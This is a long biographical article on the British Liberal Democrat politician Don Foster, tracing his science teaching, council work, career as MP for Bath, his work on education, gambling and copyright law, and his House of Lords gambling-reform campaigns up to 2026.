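# Don Foster, Lord Foster of Bath: a career from science teaching to the House of Lords

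## Science teaching, Avon County Council and education policy, 1969–1999

Donald Michael Ellison Foster, Baron Foster of Bath (born 31 March 1947), is a British Liberal Democrat politician. He was the member of Parliament for Bath from 1992 to 2015 and has sat in the House of Lords since October 2015. He chairs the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, according to *Lord Foster of Bath*, his profile on the parliamentary monitoring website TheyWorkForYou. Before entering Parliament he taught science, developed classroom materials, trained teachers and chaired a county's education committee. Education was also his first subject at Westminster. He later covered transport and culture and held office in the 2010–2015 coalition government.

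The UK Parliament has two houses, the House of Commons and the House of Lords. Voters in each constituency elect one member of the Commons (an MP), and a government needs the support of a majority of MPs. The Lords examines and revises legislation. Voters do not elect its members, most of whom are life peers, appointed for life and unable to pass on their titles. In either house, a frontbench spokesman speaks for a party on one policy area, and whips, led by a chief whip, organise the party's votes. A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or peers that takes evidence on a subject and publishes reports, to which the government normally replies.

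### Teaching and science books

Foster comes from Preston in Lancashire. He studied physics and psychology at Keele University and trained there as a teacher. *Lord Foster of Bath* (Pearce, 2016), an oration for an honorary degree from the University of Bath, gives 1968 as the year he graduated, but Bath Liberal Democrats' *Don's Biography* gives 1969. He started his first job in 1969, which fits either date if he spent a year on his teaching certificate after the degree.

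Foster taught science at Sevenoaks School, an independent school in Kent, from 1969 to 1975. From 1975 to 1980 he directed the science project at the Resources for Learning Development Unit in Avon, the county that then covered Bristol and Bath. He lectured in education at Bristol University from 1980 to 1989. These dates come from UK Parliament's *Lord Foster of Bath*. He also took a master's degree in education from the University of Bath in 1981, which may explain why the government's biography page, *The Rt Hon Don Foster*, lists him as a lecturer at Bath. Parliament's record, Pearce and his local party all give Bristol.

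The Avon unit began in 1974 as a teachers' co-operative. Its staff produced materials in English, mathematics, social studies, French and science for the lower years of secondary school, and helped teachers to use them. The materials were designed for resource-based learning, in which pupils learn mainly from materials, individually and without depending on the teacher for each step. The staff used this method to try to solve the problem of mixed-ability classes, where a single lesson from the blackboard could leave some pupils behind and hold others back. Foster wrote a 121-page book on the method, *Resource Based Learning in Science* (1979), for the Association for Science Education.

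In the unit's version, teachers first chose a topic and agreed what pupils should learn from it. They collected and numbered booklets, tapes, filmstrips and textbooks, and wrote task cards with instructions for using particular items. A chain of task cards made up a "learning route", and pupils could share a common core of tasks before taking different routes. Each pupil recorded finished and current tasks on a contract card, and had to pass a short test before going further. The teacher spent much of the lesson consulting with one or two pupils at a time, going over their work and settling what came next. Science needed a variation because equipment and safety kept the teacher moving around the room, whereas a mathematics teacher could sit at a desk while pupils came up in turn.

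Pupils gained some freedom over pace and depth, but little over content, which the teacher still chose. The system also took a lot of preparation. Some teachers bought the unit's materials but left them in cupboards or used them as ordinary textbooks, and the unit's staff turned increasingly to training.

Foster's other science books were for both pupils and teachers. With Coyle, Cumming and five others, he wrote *Reading about science* (1982), whose fourth volume covered gases, acids and the Earth for readers aged 14 to 16. He edited *Teaching Science 11-13* (1987) with Cecil Powell and Roger Lock. It discussed questions raised by the rethinking of science education in the middle school years, and its publisher aimed it at colleges and universities, where people like Foster were training teachers. He also wrote *Science with Gas* (1981). The title amused Rafferty, who profiled Foster in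 *Jiminy Cricket in a denim jacket*, published in the teachers' weekly Tes in about 1998. "We've lost the excitement that existed in the 60s and 70s," Foster told Rafferty, and he blamed politicians for dumbing down the profession.

### Avon County Council

Foster was elected to Avon County Council in 1981 for Cabot ward in Bristol. Pearce gave two reasons for Foster's candidacy: a British National Party rally at his children's primary school and the poor state of local services for elderly people. His local party's biography gives the same reasons, though it refers more loosely to the fascist movement.

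From 1981 to 1986 Foster led the council group of the SDP–Liberal Alliance, an electoral pact between the Social Democratic Party and the Liberal Party. The two parties merged in 1988 to form the Liberal Democrats. He then chaired the education committee, from 1986 according to Parliament's record or 1987 according to Rafferty, until he left the council in 1989. He also sat on the executive of the Association of County Councils from 1985.

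Avon was a local education authority (LEA), the tier of local government responsible for state schools, so the chairmanship put him in charge of a service he had worked in. Pearce, Rafferty and the local party all mention the post but describe no decision he took in it. His later policies reflect a former councillor's loyalties, since he wanted councils to keep a role in running schools while Conservative ministers were encouraging schools to leave council control. He left the council and the university in 1989 and worked as a management consultant at Pannell Kerr Forster until he entered Parliament.

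### Bristol East and Bath

His first parliamentary contest was Bristol East at the 1987 general election. He came third, 11,659 votes behind the Conservative winner, Jonathan Sayeed.

In 1992 Foster stood in Bath against Chris Patten, the chairman of the Conservative Party. The Conservatives won their fourth general election in a row, but Patten lost his seat to Foster by 3,768 votes and went on to become governor of Hong Kong. The votes below come from UK Parliament's *1992 General Election* and its page for 1997, when Foster defended the seat on new boundaries.

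| Bath | 1992 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Don Foster, Liberal Democrat | 25,718 | 26,169 |
| Conservative | 21,950 | 16,850 |
| Labour | 4,102 | 8,828 |
| Others | 801 | 2,142 |
| Turnout | 82.5% | 76.2% |

The usual explanation for Patten's defeat was tactical voting. Times Higher Education's *Foster faces tactical legacy* (1997) reported that thousands of Labour-inclined voters had backed Foster to defeat Patten, and Tes's *Why Lib Dems' Foster fears an early Bath* (1997) gave much the same account. Tim Bush, Labour's candidate in 1997, hoped to win back an estimated 12,000 of them, a number that others derided. But Patten's previous majority had been only 1,412, according to the BBC, so a fairly small shift in votes was enough to unseat him. Davis (2002) wrote in *Jerom Murch and Civic Gospel* that the result surprised many people in the country but also reaffirmed a Liberal strength in Bath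 that went back to the Victorian period.

The 1997 result gives some reason to doubt that Foster depended on tactical votes from Labour supporters. He had told Tes that he was not at all certain of holding the seat, partly because new boundaries had brought in an estimated 4,000 more Conservative voters. Labour's vote then more than doubled, but Foster's majority still rose to 9,319 and his share of the vote stayed a little under 49%. The boundary changes make the comparison rough, and some Labour voters may well have returned to their party while former Conservatives replaced them.

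### Education spokesman

Paddy Ashdown, the Liberal Democrat leader, made Foster education spokesman in 1992, but sources differ on when he gave up the post. In UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career*, the education entry ends in June 1995 and a "Work and Pensions" entry covers the next two years. The government's page lists him as education spokesman until 1999, and the press of the time supports the later date. Times Higher Education called him "education and employment spokesman" in January 1996, and he was still speaking for the party on education when Thomson (1999), in *Life after Ashdown*, interviewed him in June 1999. The government had merged its education and employment departments in the summer of 1995. Probably Foster's title changed to match, and Parliament's list puts the employment half under the department that later took it over. He also sat on the education and employment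 select committee from 1995 to 1999.

Foster's main theme was education funding. The Liberal Democrats promised an extra £2 billion a year, paid for by adding a penny in the pound to income tax. They had made the same promise before the 1992 election, so the idea was not his. Tired of the accusation that the party had spent the same money many times over, he produced detailed costings, which Tes' *Pounds 10 billion extra from 45p per week* (1997) reported that February. Cutting all primary classes to 30 pupils or fewer would cost about £1.2 billion over five years, including training extra teachers but not new buildings. Books and equipment would get £626 million in the first year and less after that. Foster called payment of income tax "a subscription to a civilised society" and thought it dishonest of politicians to demand better results from schools without paying for them.

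He put the cost at 45 pence a week for the average taxpayer, or the price of a packet of peanuts in the pub, according to Tes' *That's 4.5 bn packets of peanuts, please*. This is hard to reconcile with the £2 billion. At 45 pence a week a person pays £23.40 a year, so raising £2 billion would take about 85 million people, well above the country's population. Either better-off taxpayers were to pay far more than his average taxpayer, or the 45 pence covered only part of the cost.

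Labour and Conservative politicians both criticised the plan. David Blunkett, Labour's education spokesman, argued that voters in 1992 had refused to pay more for benefits they could not see reaching their own families, and Foster admitted he was unsure whether Labour was right. When Foster challenged Labour in 1996 to "put up or shut up" on funding for colleges and universities, a Labour spokesman replied that his party was preparing for government and did not have "the luxury of permanent opposition". Alison McNair, the Conservative candidate in Bath, said education could get more money only if the economy grew. A more technical objection was that the government had taken a penny off income tax since the Liberal Democrats first made their offer, so the party might now need to add two.

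McNair and Bush could also use proposed local education cuts against Foster. The Liberal Democrats were the largest party on the new Bath and North East Somerset council, which had proposed a package with 4% cuts in education. Foster blamed the row on poor public relations and said government policy had forced such cuts on many councils. Bush also said people in Bath were tired of hearing their MP talk about little but education.

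After the election, party leaders told journalists that they would probably abandon the penny. Foster told Passmore (1997), in *Lib-Dems urge early start for Pounds 1bn raid*, that the policy had always been to add it "if necessary". He also attached this condition to the £2 billion in *talkback*, an undated letter to The Independent. His colleague Phil Willis, a former headteacher, warned against letting senior party members talk the commitment away.

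Nursery education was the first spending priority. In 1994 Foster published a pamphlet on it, *Making the Right Start: Nursery Education and Care*, as well as *Investing in Education*. Wynn Davies, in *LibDems plan nurseries for all under-fives*, reported the party's plan to guarantee places with qualified staff, led by a graduate. At a party conference, probably in 1995, delegates voted to provide this within one Parliament for every three- and four-year-old whose parents wanted it. Passmore, in *Mr Meticulous and Mr Honest*, described Foster opening the debate with jokes from children's books, calling the chancellor Mr Greedy and the prime minister Mr Muddle. Some of the doubts came from within his party. An education spokeswoman from Cumbria saw no need for a graduate to run a playgroup set up by hill farmers' wives, and another speaker expected more bureaucracy.

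The party rejected the Conservative alternative, vouchers that parents could spend on a nursery place, because the scheme neither ensured quality nor brought in new money. Foster told the conference that early years would absorb half of the £2 billion, but the costings of February 1997 gave nursery places £99 million in the first year and £488 million in the fifth, less than a quarter of the annual total. In a poll for the Association of Teachers and Lecturers, four people in five had supported the extra penny, but only just over half thought it would happen. A draft party paper of January 1998, summarised in Tes' *Lib Dems on early years* (1998), proposed a nursery curriculum from the age of three and a school starting age of six, with formal lessons in reading and number delayed until then.

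Foster took his greatest risk within his party over higher education. In 1994 he staked his job on telling the Brighton conference that its policy had to be rethought from scratch. A working group then considered giving students credits for a set amount of study, which they could use at any college or university with a place for them. Times Higher Education's *Lib-Dems push voucher funding* (1995) described these too as vouchers, but here institutions would keep some core funding and local authorities would decide how much study each person qualified for. Students would also receive an allowance for living costs and repay it through taxation once they earned enough. Foster said that quality should come before expansion if money ran short. He later told Thomson that maintenance grants and free tuition together "simply didn't add up", and that he had won the argument despite protests at conference.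 The party still supported free tuition, and in 1997 its conference condemned the Labour government's fees as "a student poll tax".

His views on schools were closest to those of teachers. He wanted a national curriculum that filled only half of teaching time, less frequent inspections with more advice afterwards, and an end to exam league tables. He also wanted a General Teaching Council to set standards for the profession. He would have returned grant-maintained schools, which had left council control and were funded by central government, to local education authorities with a "light touch". He opposed selecting pupils by ability but would have left the decision to local councils. That made it awkward for him to call Labour's record on selection "a major betrayal" after 1997.

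After Labour's victory that year, Foster kept the same job but received more attention. Rafferty considered him the effective opposition on education while the Conservatives were weak, and quoted a colleague who said Foster had a huge ego and an even greater work rate. Foster secured a clause in the School Standards and Framework Bill to end corporal punishment in private schools. Conservative MPs had kept the debate going all night, so he succeeded at six in the morning, too late for the newspapers.

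In June 1999 Foster began campaigning to succeed Ashdown as leader. He wanted closer links with Labour, provided that the Liberal Democrats first told voters what they hoped to gain, ruled out a merger and stayed free to oppose the government. Thomson noted that many members did not want to move that close to Labour. Charles Kennedy became leader that summer, and Foster moved to the environment, transport and the regions brief. He returned to the subject of education in 2003 with *From the Three Rs to the Three Cs: A Personal View of Education*.

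## Transport, culture and the coalition government, 1999–2015

Foster shadowed environment, transport and the regions from June 1999 to June 2001. TheyWorkForYou lists no frontbench post for him in the following year, then lists him as transport spokesman from June 2002. A government department combining transport with local government existed only briefly, during the missing year, so the list is probably missing an entry. He moved to culture, media and sport in July 2003 and kept that role until he became a minister in 2012.

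### Campaigns in Bath

Foster's transport work overlapped with a local complaint about tour buses in Bath. According to Pearce, he helped to change government policy so that councils could control the operators. Pearce also credited him with the larger achievements of obtaining government funding for work on the old stone mines under Combe Down, on the southern edge of the city, and getting pensioners of Stothert & Pitt, a Bath engineering firm, into a compensation scheme. The firm had belonged to Robert Maxwell, the publisher whose companies' pension funds were found after his death in 1991 to be short of hundreds of millions of pounds.

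He also lobbied for money for the Western Riverside development, saved several post offices from closure and held a "seagull summit" in 2012. Pearce was giving a tribute at a degree ceremony, so the account centres on Foster. Other people must have contributed to results that needed public money or a change of national policy.

### The Gambling Act 2005

Foster knew little about gambling until 2004, when he joined the committee of MPs examining the Gambling Bill. The bill replaced laws that dated mostly from the 1960s. According to a research paper by the Welsh Assembly's Members' Research Service, it set up a Gambling Commission to license operators, moved the licensing of premises to councils and made it a crime to cause a child to gamble.

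The Commons debated the principle of the bill on 1 November 2004. According to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, Foster said about 90% of it was good but he would vote against it. He welcomed the new regulator, which could withdraw licences, impose higher fines and inspect premises, and he wanted it to cover internet gambling. In one survey, an 11-year-old girl had registered with 30 of 37 gambling sites. He doubted that the industry's promised £3 million a year for problem gamblers would be enough, since it came to 0.035% of the £8.5 billion people spent on gambling.

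Foster objected to about a tenth of the bill, the part on "super-casinos", which were very large casinos with up to 1,250 machines each, some offering unlimited prizes. The government expected 20 to 40 of them. If 40 opened at full size and a tenth of their machines had unlimited prizes, Britain would have 5,000 such machines without any trial of their effects. Foster thought super-casinos would add to the 300,000 or more people who already had a gambling problem. He proposed starting with one or two in each region, in places people would have to make a deliberate trip to reach, with a membership requirement and more research before the new machines were introduced. The bill allowed a council to refuse all casinos for three years, but Foster argued that it gave councils no clear power to accept one casino and reject another.

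He also worried about funding for London's bid to host the 2012 Olympics. Part of it was to come from the National Lottery, which would compete with the new casinos. He said that even a 2.5% fall in lottery sales would cost good causes almost £50 million a year, including £27 million from the Olympic lottery fund, and asked ministers how they would fill the gap.

Labour MPs, including Tony Banks, asked Foster why he did not let the bill through and improve it in committee. Another accused the Liberal Democrats of voting against the protection of children. Foster replied that the government's concessions were not yet in the bill and that its basic assumptions were wrong. He was less sure about jobs. When he quoted a forecast that super-casinos would create no significant employment, a Labour MP told him of a report predicting large job gains in west Lancashire. Foster admitted he had not heard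 of it, but said that conflicting evidence was a reason to go slowly.

The government went further on super-casinos than Foster had asked. With an election approaching, it cut the permitted number from eight to one, and the bill became law on 7 April 2005, according to *Gambling Bill votes*, a record by the campaign group The Christian Institute.

Fixed-odds betting terminals, the electronic gambling machines in betting shops, received less attention, though Foster later campaigned against them in the House of Lords. He had asked in September 2004 whether the government would review them. Richard Caborn, the minister, said in a written answer in Hansard (2004) that he was waiting for research the bookmakers' trade association had commissioned at his request, and that the bill would regulate the machines. Foster recalled in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling (Categorisation and Use of B2 Gaming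 Machines) Bill Debate* (2016) that the committee had discussed the terminals but spent most of its time on super-casinos.

### The Digital Economy Act 2010

Foster took positions on copyright in 2010 and returned to the subject in the 2020s, when AI companies were doing the copying. The Labour government's Digital Economy Bill was partly an attempt to reduce illegal file-sharing, in which people pass copies of music and films directly between their computers. A copyright owner could join a file-sharing network, note the internet address of a connection that was sharing its work and report it to the internet provider, which would then write to the customer. If letters did not work, ministers could later make providers use "technical measures", such as slowing or suspending a customer's connection.

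| Proposal | Foster's position in April 2010 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letters to customers | Supported, with protection for libraries, universities and public wi-fi | Became law |
| Slower or suspended connections | Last resort only, on clear evidence and after a further vote in Parliament | Became law as a reserve power |
| Court orders to block websites | Opposed, although his party had first proposed them | Became law as a power to make regulations |
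| Licences to use works whose owners cannot be found | Opposed without a proper debate | Removed |
| The bill as a whole | Voted against | Passed |

The Commons first debated the Digital Economy Bill on 6 April 2010, the day Gordon Brown called the general election, and MPs had two days for it. About 40 attended the first debate, and Foster was the only Liberal Democrat, according to *The legislative farce of the Digital Economy Bill*, a commentary by the law firm Pinsent Masons. He said a good deal about the lack of time. He also criticised Conservative plans for the BBC licence fee, including spending some of it on broadband, and thought the government had failed to explain the benefits of digital radio, according to ITPro's *Live blog*.

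Foster accepted that illegal copying was costing the creative industries hundreds of millions of pounds and that Parliament should act. He was willing to support the file-sharing clauses on three conditions, which he set out in committee the next day (Hansard, 2010). The first was a stronger role for the next Parliament. Ministers would have to publish any order for technical measures in draft and consider comments for 60 days before asking both houses to approve it. Foster's amendment would also have let a committee stop the order unless the full house overruled it. The government offered the 60 days but not the power to stop the order, and he said this went "a long way, if not the whole way".

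His second condition concerned places such as universities and cafés, where one internet address may serve hundreds of people and a single file-sharer could put everyone's connection at risk. The third was more time for Ofcom, the communications regulator, to write the detailed rules. Ofcom had six months, and consultation with other European countries would take three of them. Stephen Timms, the minister, promised to reject any rules that ignored libraries and universities, and pointed out that the six months would not start until two months after the bill became law. Foster withdrew both amendments, having gained something on each condition, though mostly assurances.

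Website blocking was more awkward for Foster. Liberal Democrat and Conservative peers had added a blocking clause to the Digital Economy Bill, replacing one that he said gave the secretary of state "unfettered powers". The new clause was aimed at illegal download sites. A third of illegal activity did not come from file-sharing, and Foster blamed these sites for most of it. After protests, he withdrew his support in a letter to Bridget Fox, a Liberal Democrat candidate, who published it. ITPro's *Lib Dems speak out against Digital Economy Bill* quoted the letter. Foster also wrote that the party was "unconvinced of the merits" of suspending accounts or slowing connections, but he gave those powers conditional support a few weeks later.

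The government then replaced the clause with a power to make regulations on blocking. Foster objected that courts could block a site because it was "likely to" be used for infringement, and that a rule covering sites that helped people find illegal copies might include Google. Blocks could also last indefinitely, and customers might simply change provider. He also complained that copyright owners did not have to do enough to warn a site's owner before going to court. This point was weaker, because the new clause required notice to the site's operators, although the notice could be published rather than sent directly. An MP who thought his party had changed sides called his speech "the most elegant of U-turns". Foster said it would be foolish to ignore serious problems once people had pointed them out.

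Foster voted against the bill. *The Digital Economy Bill 'saints'*, on the party supporters' blog Lib Dem Voice, and Open Rights Group's *Digital Economy Bill* both list him among its opponents. Iptegrity's *Parliament does a squalid deal and betrays Internet users* accused him of supporting the file-sharing clauses and so betraying party members, who had condemned the entire bill at their spring conference. That is a fair description of his view of those clauses, despite his final vote. In October 2010 he told Julian Huppert, another Liberal Democrat MP, that the clauses did not abandon the presumption of innocence and were "going the right way". But he compared blocking sites in advance to *Minority Report*, a film in which the police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

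That debate was mainly about privacy, and Foster was as suspicious of companies that collected data as he was of people who copied music. In Parallel Parliament's *The Internet and Privacy Debate* (2010), he distinguished between a person photographing a house and Google photographing whole streets, because Google did so on a huge scale and for profit. He also raised the "scraping" of data from the internet and criticised BT's trials of Phorm, a system that tracked people's browsing to choose advertisements for them. He said there was no evidence that the public had known about the trials. He thought Parliament had to balance people's privacy against other people's livelihoods.

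Foster set out his views on copyright most fully in July 2011, in a debate on a government-commissioned review by Ian Hargreaves. In his speech, published in Parallel Parliament's *Intellectual Property (Hargreaves Report)* (2011), he was "very pleased" that Hargreaves had not recommended American "fair use", a broad defence that lets courts allow copying without permission. He also thought Hargreaves had been too quick to dismiss the industry's research on piracy as "lobbynomics", though he admitted that the evidence was mixed.

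Hargreaves had proposed a digital copyright exchange, where people could find and buy licences. Foster liked the idea but wanted the exchange to begin by directing people to the licensing systems that industries already had. It would use common codes so that a film-maker could trace the music, script and stills in a clip. He said that joining had to be voluntary and that forcing people to put their work on the exchange was not "the sort of liberal society in which I want to live". He thought creators who stayed out should keep the full protection of the law.

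He was cautious about new exceptions to copyright. If a parody made a lot of money, he said, the original creator should receive a share and be able to object to the use. Hargreaves suggested licensing works with no known owner for a nominal fee, but Foster worried that this gave users little reason to search hard for the owner and raised no money for a better search. He also thought that an owner who came forward after one of these works had become a bestseller should be able to benefit. He now regretted that the 2010 bill had lost its clause on works with no known owner. He had expected to vote against it at the time because he objected to passing it without hearing photographers' concerns.

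### Coalition backbencher

The 2010 election left no party with a majority, and the Liberal Democrats formed a coalition with the Conservatives. Foster seconded the motion thanking the Queen for her speech setting out the new government's programme. Pearce called him the first Liberal or Liberal Democrat to speak from the government benches for 70 years, though the gap was closer to 65, since Liberals had served in the wartime coalition until 1945. Seconding the motion traditionally falls to a "young, rising star", and Foster, who was 63, later said that this had made his speech particularly difficult.

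In December 2010 Foster voted to let universities in England charge up to £9,000 a year. Liberal Democrat candidates had pledged before the election to vote against any increase in fees, and critics accused the MPs who supported the rise of breaking their word. Foster had argued in the 1990s that the party could not afford both free tuition and maintenance grants, so the vote was not a complete reversal for him. But the party had gone into the 2010 election promising to phase fees out.

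That month he also introduced a bill to allow safe standing areas at football grounds in England and Wales, after a request from the Football Supporters' Federation. The biggest clubs had made their grounds all-seater after the Taylor Report on the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which a crush killed 97 Liverpool supporters. Foster's bill was the first of its kind since that report, but it did not become law.

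The Live Music Act 2012 had a better outcome. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had proposed letting pubs put on music for up to 200 people without a licence. The government backed the bill with some conditions, and Foster took it through the Commons. In 2011 he, Simon Hughes and Tim Farron wrote to Rupert Murdoch, asking him to drop News Corporation's bid for the broadcaster BSkyB and concentrate on cleaning up its British newspapers. Lib Dem Voice published the letter.

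### Communities minister

Foster became a junior minister at the Department for Communities and Local Government in September 2012. As culture spokesman he had gone to film premieres, football matches and the BAFTAs, and he joked in the Telegraph that he had swapped them for "Building regulations conferences". That December Lib Dem Voice thanked Foster, along with Danny Alexander and Nick Clegg, for stopping a further 1% cut to councils, worth up to £240 million, though councils still faced a 2% cut the year after.

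Pearce fairly credited him with "initiating" policy on minimum space standards for new homes. In August 2013, two months before Foster left, the department consulted on housing standards, including whether England should have a national space standard. It published the standard in March 2015 and let councils decide whether to require it.

Pearce also said that Foster had acted against fixed-odds betting terminals, but there is less evidence for this. *The Rt Hon Don Foster*, the government's biography page, records his appointment but lists neither policy. Shortly before he left the department, the party's conference considered a motion on high street gambling, which Lib Dem Voice reported under the headline "Don Foster declares war on betting shops". The motion asked Liberal Democrats in government to push for betting shops to have their own planning category, so that they could no longer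 move into a former bank without permission, and for councils to be able to consider the combined effect of several gambling premises when deciding on a licence. This suggests that ministers had not yet secured either change.

The government created the separate planning category in April 2015, a year and a half after Foster left the department. This gave councils more control over new betting shops but did not limit how much people could bet on the terminals inside them. Foster was still supporting a bill about the terminals in March 2016. He may well have argued for action as a minister, but most of what he wanted had not yet happened.

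### Chief whip

Foster became the Liberal Democrats' chief whip in October 2013. The Mail on Sunday reported that Clegg had hoped to appoint Nick Harvey, a former defence minister, who turned the job down.

The coalition's two parties had separate whips, whereas in a single-party government the chief whip is responsible for the votes of all the government's MPs. The Conservatives could not rely on winning votes alone, so Foster had to bring out Liberal Democrat MPs for measures that the two parties had agreed. As the government's deputy chief whip, with the royal household title of Comptroller, he also helped to manage its business in the Commons. Years later he told PoliticsHome that legislation was hard to timetable because unexpected events could quickly upset a careful plan.

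As chief whip, Foster also handled party discipline. In the summer of 2014 David Ward, the Liberal Democrat MP for Bradford East, wrote on Twitter that if he lived in Gaza he would "probably" fire a rocket. Ward apologised the next day, saying that he condemned violence on both sides and had not meant to support rocket attacks. Party rules still required him to meet Foster. They met about three weeks later, and Foster decided to take no further action, so Ward kept his place in the parliamentary party.

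"How to deal with the whips? You don't have to," Foster wrote in a guide for new MPs in The House magazine. "The whips deal with you." But he also said that whips could no longer use an MP's private life as a threat, so they relied more on persuasion.

### Leaving the Commons

In January 2014 Foster announced that he would stand down at the next election, after what would be "23 wonderful years" as MP for Bath. He called it a very difficult decision. At a five-hour meeting, more than 180 local party members chose Steve Bradley, a former Lambeth councillor, from six candidates to stand in his place. Foster stayed on as chief whip until the election and said goodbye to the party conference with a song.

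The Liberal Democrats fell from 57 seats to eight in May 2015, losing Bath to the Conservative Ben Howlett.

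## Committees and campaigns in the House of Lords, 2015–2026

Foster became a life peer on 7 October 2015, five months after leaving the Commons. Critics accused him of hypocrisy because he had favoured abolishing the House of Lords. He answered that abolition needed peers who would vote for it. This was only partly convincing, since the coalition's bill for a mostly elected Lords had failed in 2012 because Conservative MPs rebelled, before peers had voted on it. Still, if reformers had refused every peerage, they would have left the seats to people who liked the house as it was.

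He spoke for the Liberal Democrats on business, energy and industrial strategy from October 2016 to June 2017. Since then he has worked mainly through select committees and cross-party campaigns. But he is a former chief whip and has remained loyal to his party. By mid-2025 he had voted 71 times in the Parliament elected in 2024, never against most of his party colleagues, according to UK Parliament.

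| Committee | Role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing Act 2003 | Member | June 2016 – April 2017 |
| Rural Economy | Chair | May 2018 – March 2019 |
| Gambling Industry | Member | June 2019 – June 2020 |
| International Agreements | Member | June 2020 – November 2021 |
| Communications and Digital | Member | October 2021 – January 2024 |
| Justice and Home Affairs | Chair | From early 2024 |

Foster returned to the subject of live music with the licensing committee, which found that the number of venues was falling despite the Live Music Act he had taken through the Commons. One possible cause was complaints from people who had moved into new buildings beside existing venues. The committee proposed an "agent of change" principle, which makes whoever introduces the new use responsible for dealing with the noise. Scotland put the principle into law in 2019, but in England it remained guidance.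 Foster supported an amendment to make it law there in September 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lord Foster of Bath debates*.

### The rural economy

The Rural Economy Committee published *Time for a strategy for the rural economy* in April 2019. It concluded that successive governments had underrated the rural economy and applied policies designed for towns. Its main recommendation was a comprehensive rural strategy. It also wanted departments to check how new policies would affect rural areas from the start, a practice known as rural proofing. It called for better broadband, transport and affordable housing.

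The government agreed that rural areas needed a long-term vision but did not commit to the single strategy the committee wanted. A select committee can do little about such an answer except ask for a debate and return to the subject later. Foster's gambling campaign lasted much longer, and he had more ways to keep up the pressure.

### Peers for Gambling Reform

The Gambling Industry Committee, chaired by Lord Grade of Yarmouth, reported in July 2020. It recommended treating gambling harm as a public health issue, which meant examining the products and how companies sold them as well as the people who lost control. It called for a compulsory levy on operators, limits on online stakes, checks on whether customers could afford their losses, and an end to gambling sponsorship on sports shirts. It also wanted gambling law to cover loot boxes, the packs of random items that players buy in video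 games.

Later that year Foster and other peers set up Peers for Gambling Reform to press for these changes. He chairs the group and a charity, Action on Gambling. The government had already cut the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals from £100 to £2 in 2019, so the campaign could focus on online gambling and advertising.

The levy was its clearest success. Before it, operators decided for themselves how much to give towards research and treatment. In 2023 the UK government proposed taking 1% of what online operators keep after paying out winnings, and 0.4% from casinos and betting shops. The final rates, which took effect in April 2025, were slightly higher. In 2004 Foster had complained that the industry was offering 0.035% of what people spent on gambling, roughly a thirtieth of the levy's online rate.

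Limits on online slot machine stakes followed in the same spring, at £5 a spin for adults aged 25 and over and £2 for younger adults. These met the demand in principle, though customers aged 25 and over can still stake more than twice as much online as on a betting-shop terminal. Foster's group was one of several that had campaigned for both changes, along with bereaved families and a cross-party group of MPs. The Conservatives had adopted both policies in a 2023 White Paper, a statement of planned legislation.

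Ministers were also loosening some rules, and in June 2025 the Lords considered regulations on gaming machines in casinos. Foster objected to redactions in the government's assessment of their effects, and another peer agreed that the redactions stood out.

### The dispute over advertising

Advertising was the campaign's largest failure. In 2026 the House of Lords Liaison Committee, which follows up earlier inquiries, returned to the 2020 report with the help of some members of the original inquiry. Foster stood in for the former chair. The committee's *Gambling Harm—Time for Action* (2026) recommended a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising "as soon as practicable", after a transition period, with exemptions including advertisements at racecourses and greyhound tracks.

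The committee estimated that between 1 million and 1.5 million adults in Great Britain had a gambling problem. The industry spent over £1 billion a year on advertising and relied heavily on a small number of high-spending customers. The committee concluded that a ban would reduce gambling, and problem gambling with it, and accepted that the industry would shrink.

Foster also made an economic argument, citing a Sheffield study which estimated that a 10% fall in gambling spending could add £1.25 billion to the economy and create over 22,000 jobs, according to UK Parliament's *Comprehensive ban on gambling advertising recommended by new Lords report* (2026). Such an estimate depends on people spending the money instead at businesses that employ more staff for each pound. In 2004 he had treated conflicting forecasts about casino jobs as a reason to go slowly, and a single forecast that supports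 his side deserves the same caution.

The gambling industry attacked the committee's evidence. Grainne Hurst, chief executive of the Betting and Gaming Council, called the report "deeply misguided". *Industry challenges the evidence behind the Lords' call* (Bjoerck, 2026) reports that critics objected to the committee's use of a disputed survey and to its judging the industry's own advertising limits before they took effect. They also thought it had relied on interviews with state monopolies to dismiss the danger of driving customers to illegal sites.

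The objection about the survey is serious. It presumably refers to the Gambling Commission's newer survey, which finds several times as many problem gamblers as older health surveys did. People answer it mostly online, and gamblers may be more willing to take part. Patrick Sturgis, who reviewed it for the commission in 2024, warned that it might substantially overstate the problem. A smaller total would weaken Foster's figure of "up to a million and a half people", but would not show whether advertising does harm.

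Foster's side has had trouble with its figures before. The Advertising Standards Authority published corrections to a report by Peers for Gambling Reform. Dan Waugh, a consultant to the gambling industry, has criticised the figures Foster uses for gambling by children. Waugh's job gives him an interest in the argument, but that does not make his criticism wrong. Figures on children are easy to misread. In the Gambling Commission's 2024 survey, about a quarter of those aged 11 to 17 had spent their own money on gambling in the past year, but the most common form was arcade machines such as penny pushers and claw grabbers, which children may legally play.

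Foster continued to raise gambling in the summer of 2026. He and Lord Addington proposed 12 amendments to the Sporting Events Bill in June, and he brought some back in July, declaring his gambling-related posts both times. He also recognised that rules on commercial display could be heavy-handed, telling peers that a butcher in Weymouth had faced a £20,000 fine during the 2012 Olympics for hanging five strings of sausages in the shape of the Olympic rings. On 23 July he took part in a debate on gambling harm among young people.

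The government rejected the advertising ban in November. It also rejected most of the proposals on sport and online advertising (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Government Rejects Lords Call for a Gambling Ad Ban*). However, it agreed to close a legal gap that limited what ministers could do about online gambling advertisements (Bjoerck, 2026, *UK rejects Lords’ call for gambling ad ban*). This gives future governments more freedom to act but does not commit the current one to do so.

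Foster asked the Gambling Commission why buying Pokémon cards did not count as gambling, since customers pay without knowing which cards they will get. The regulator replied that trading-card sales fell outside the Gambling Act 2005 and that any change was up to the government, according to *Lord Foster Questions Pokemon Cards And UK Gambling Law* (2026).

### Gambling impact assessments

Foster had more direct influence over where gambling businesses could open. Under section 153 of the Gambling Act 2005, councils must "aim to permit" the use of premises for gambling. A council must approve a licence if the application fits the regulator's codes and guidance, the council's own policy and the Act's licensing objectives. Those objectives are to keep crime out of gambling, keep it fair and protect children and vulnerable people. A council cannot refuse a licence on the grounds that a street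 already has enough betting shops.

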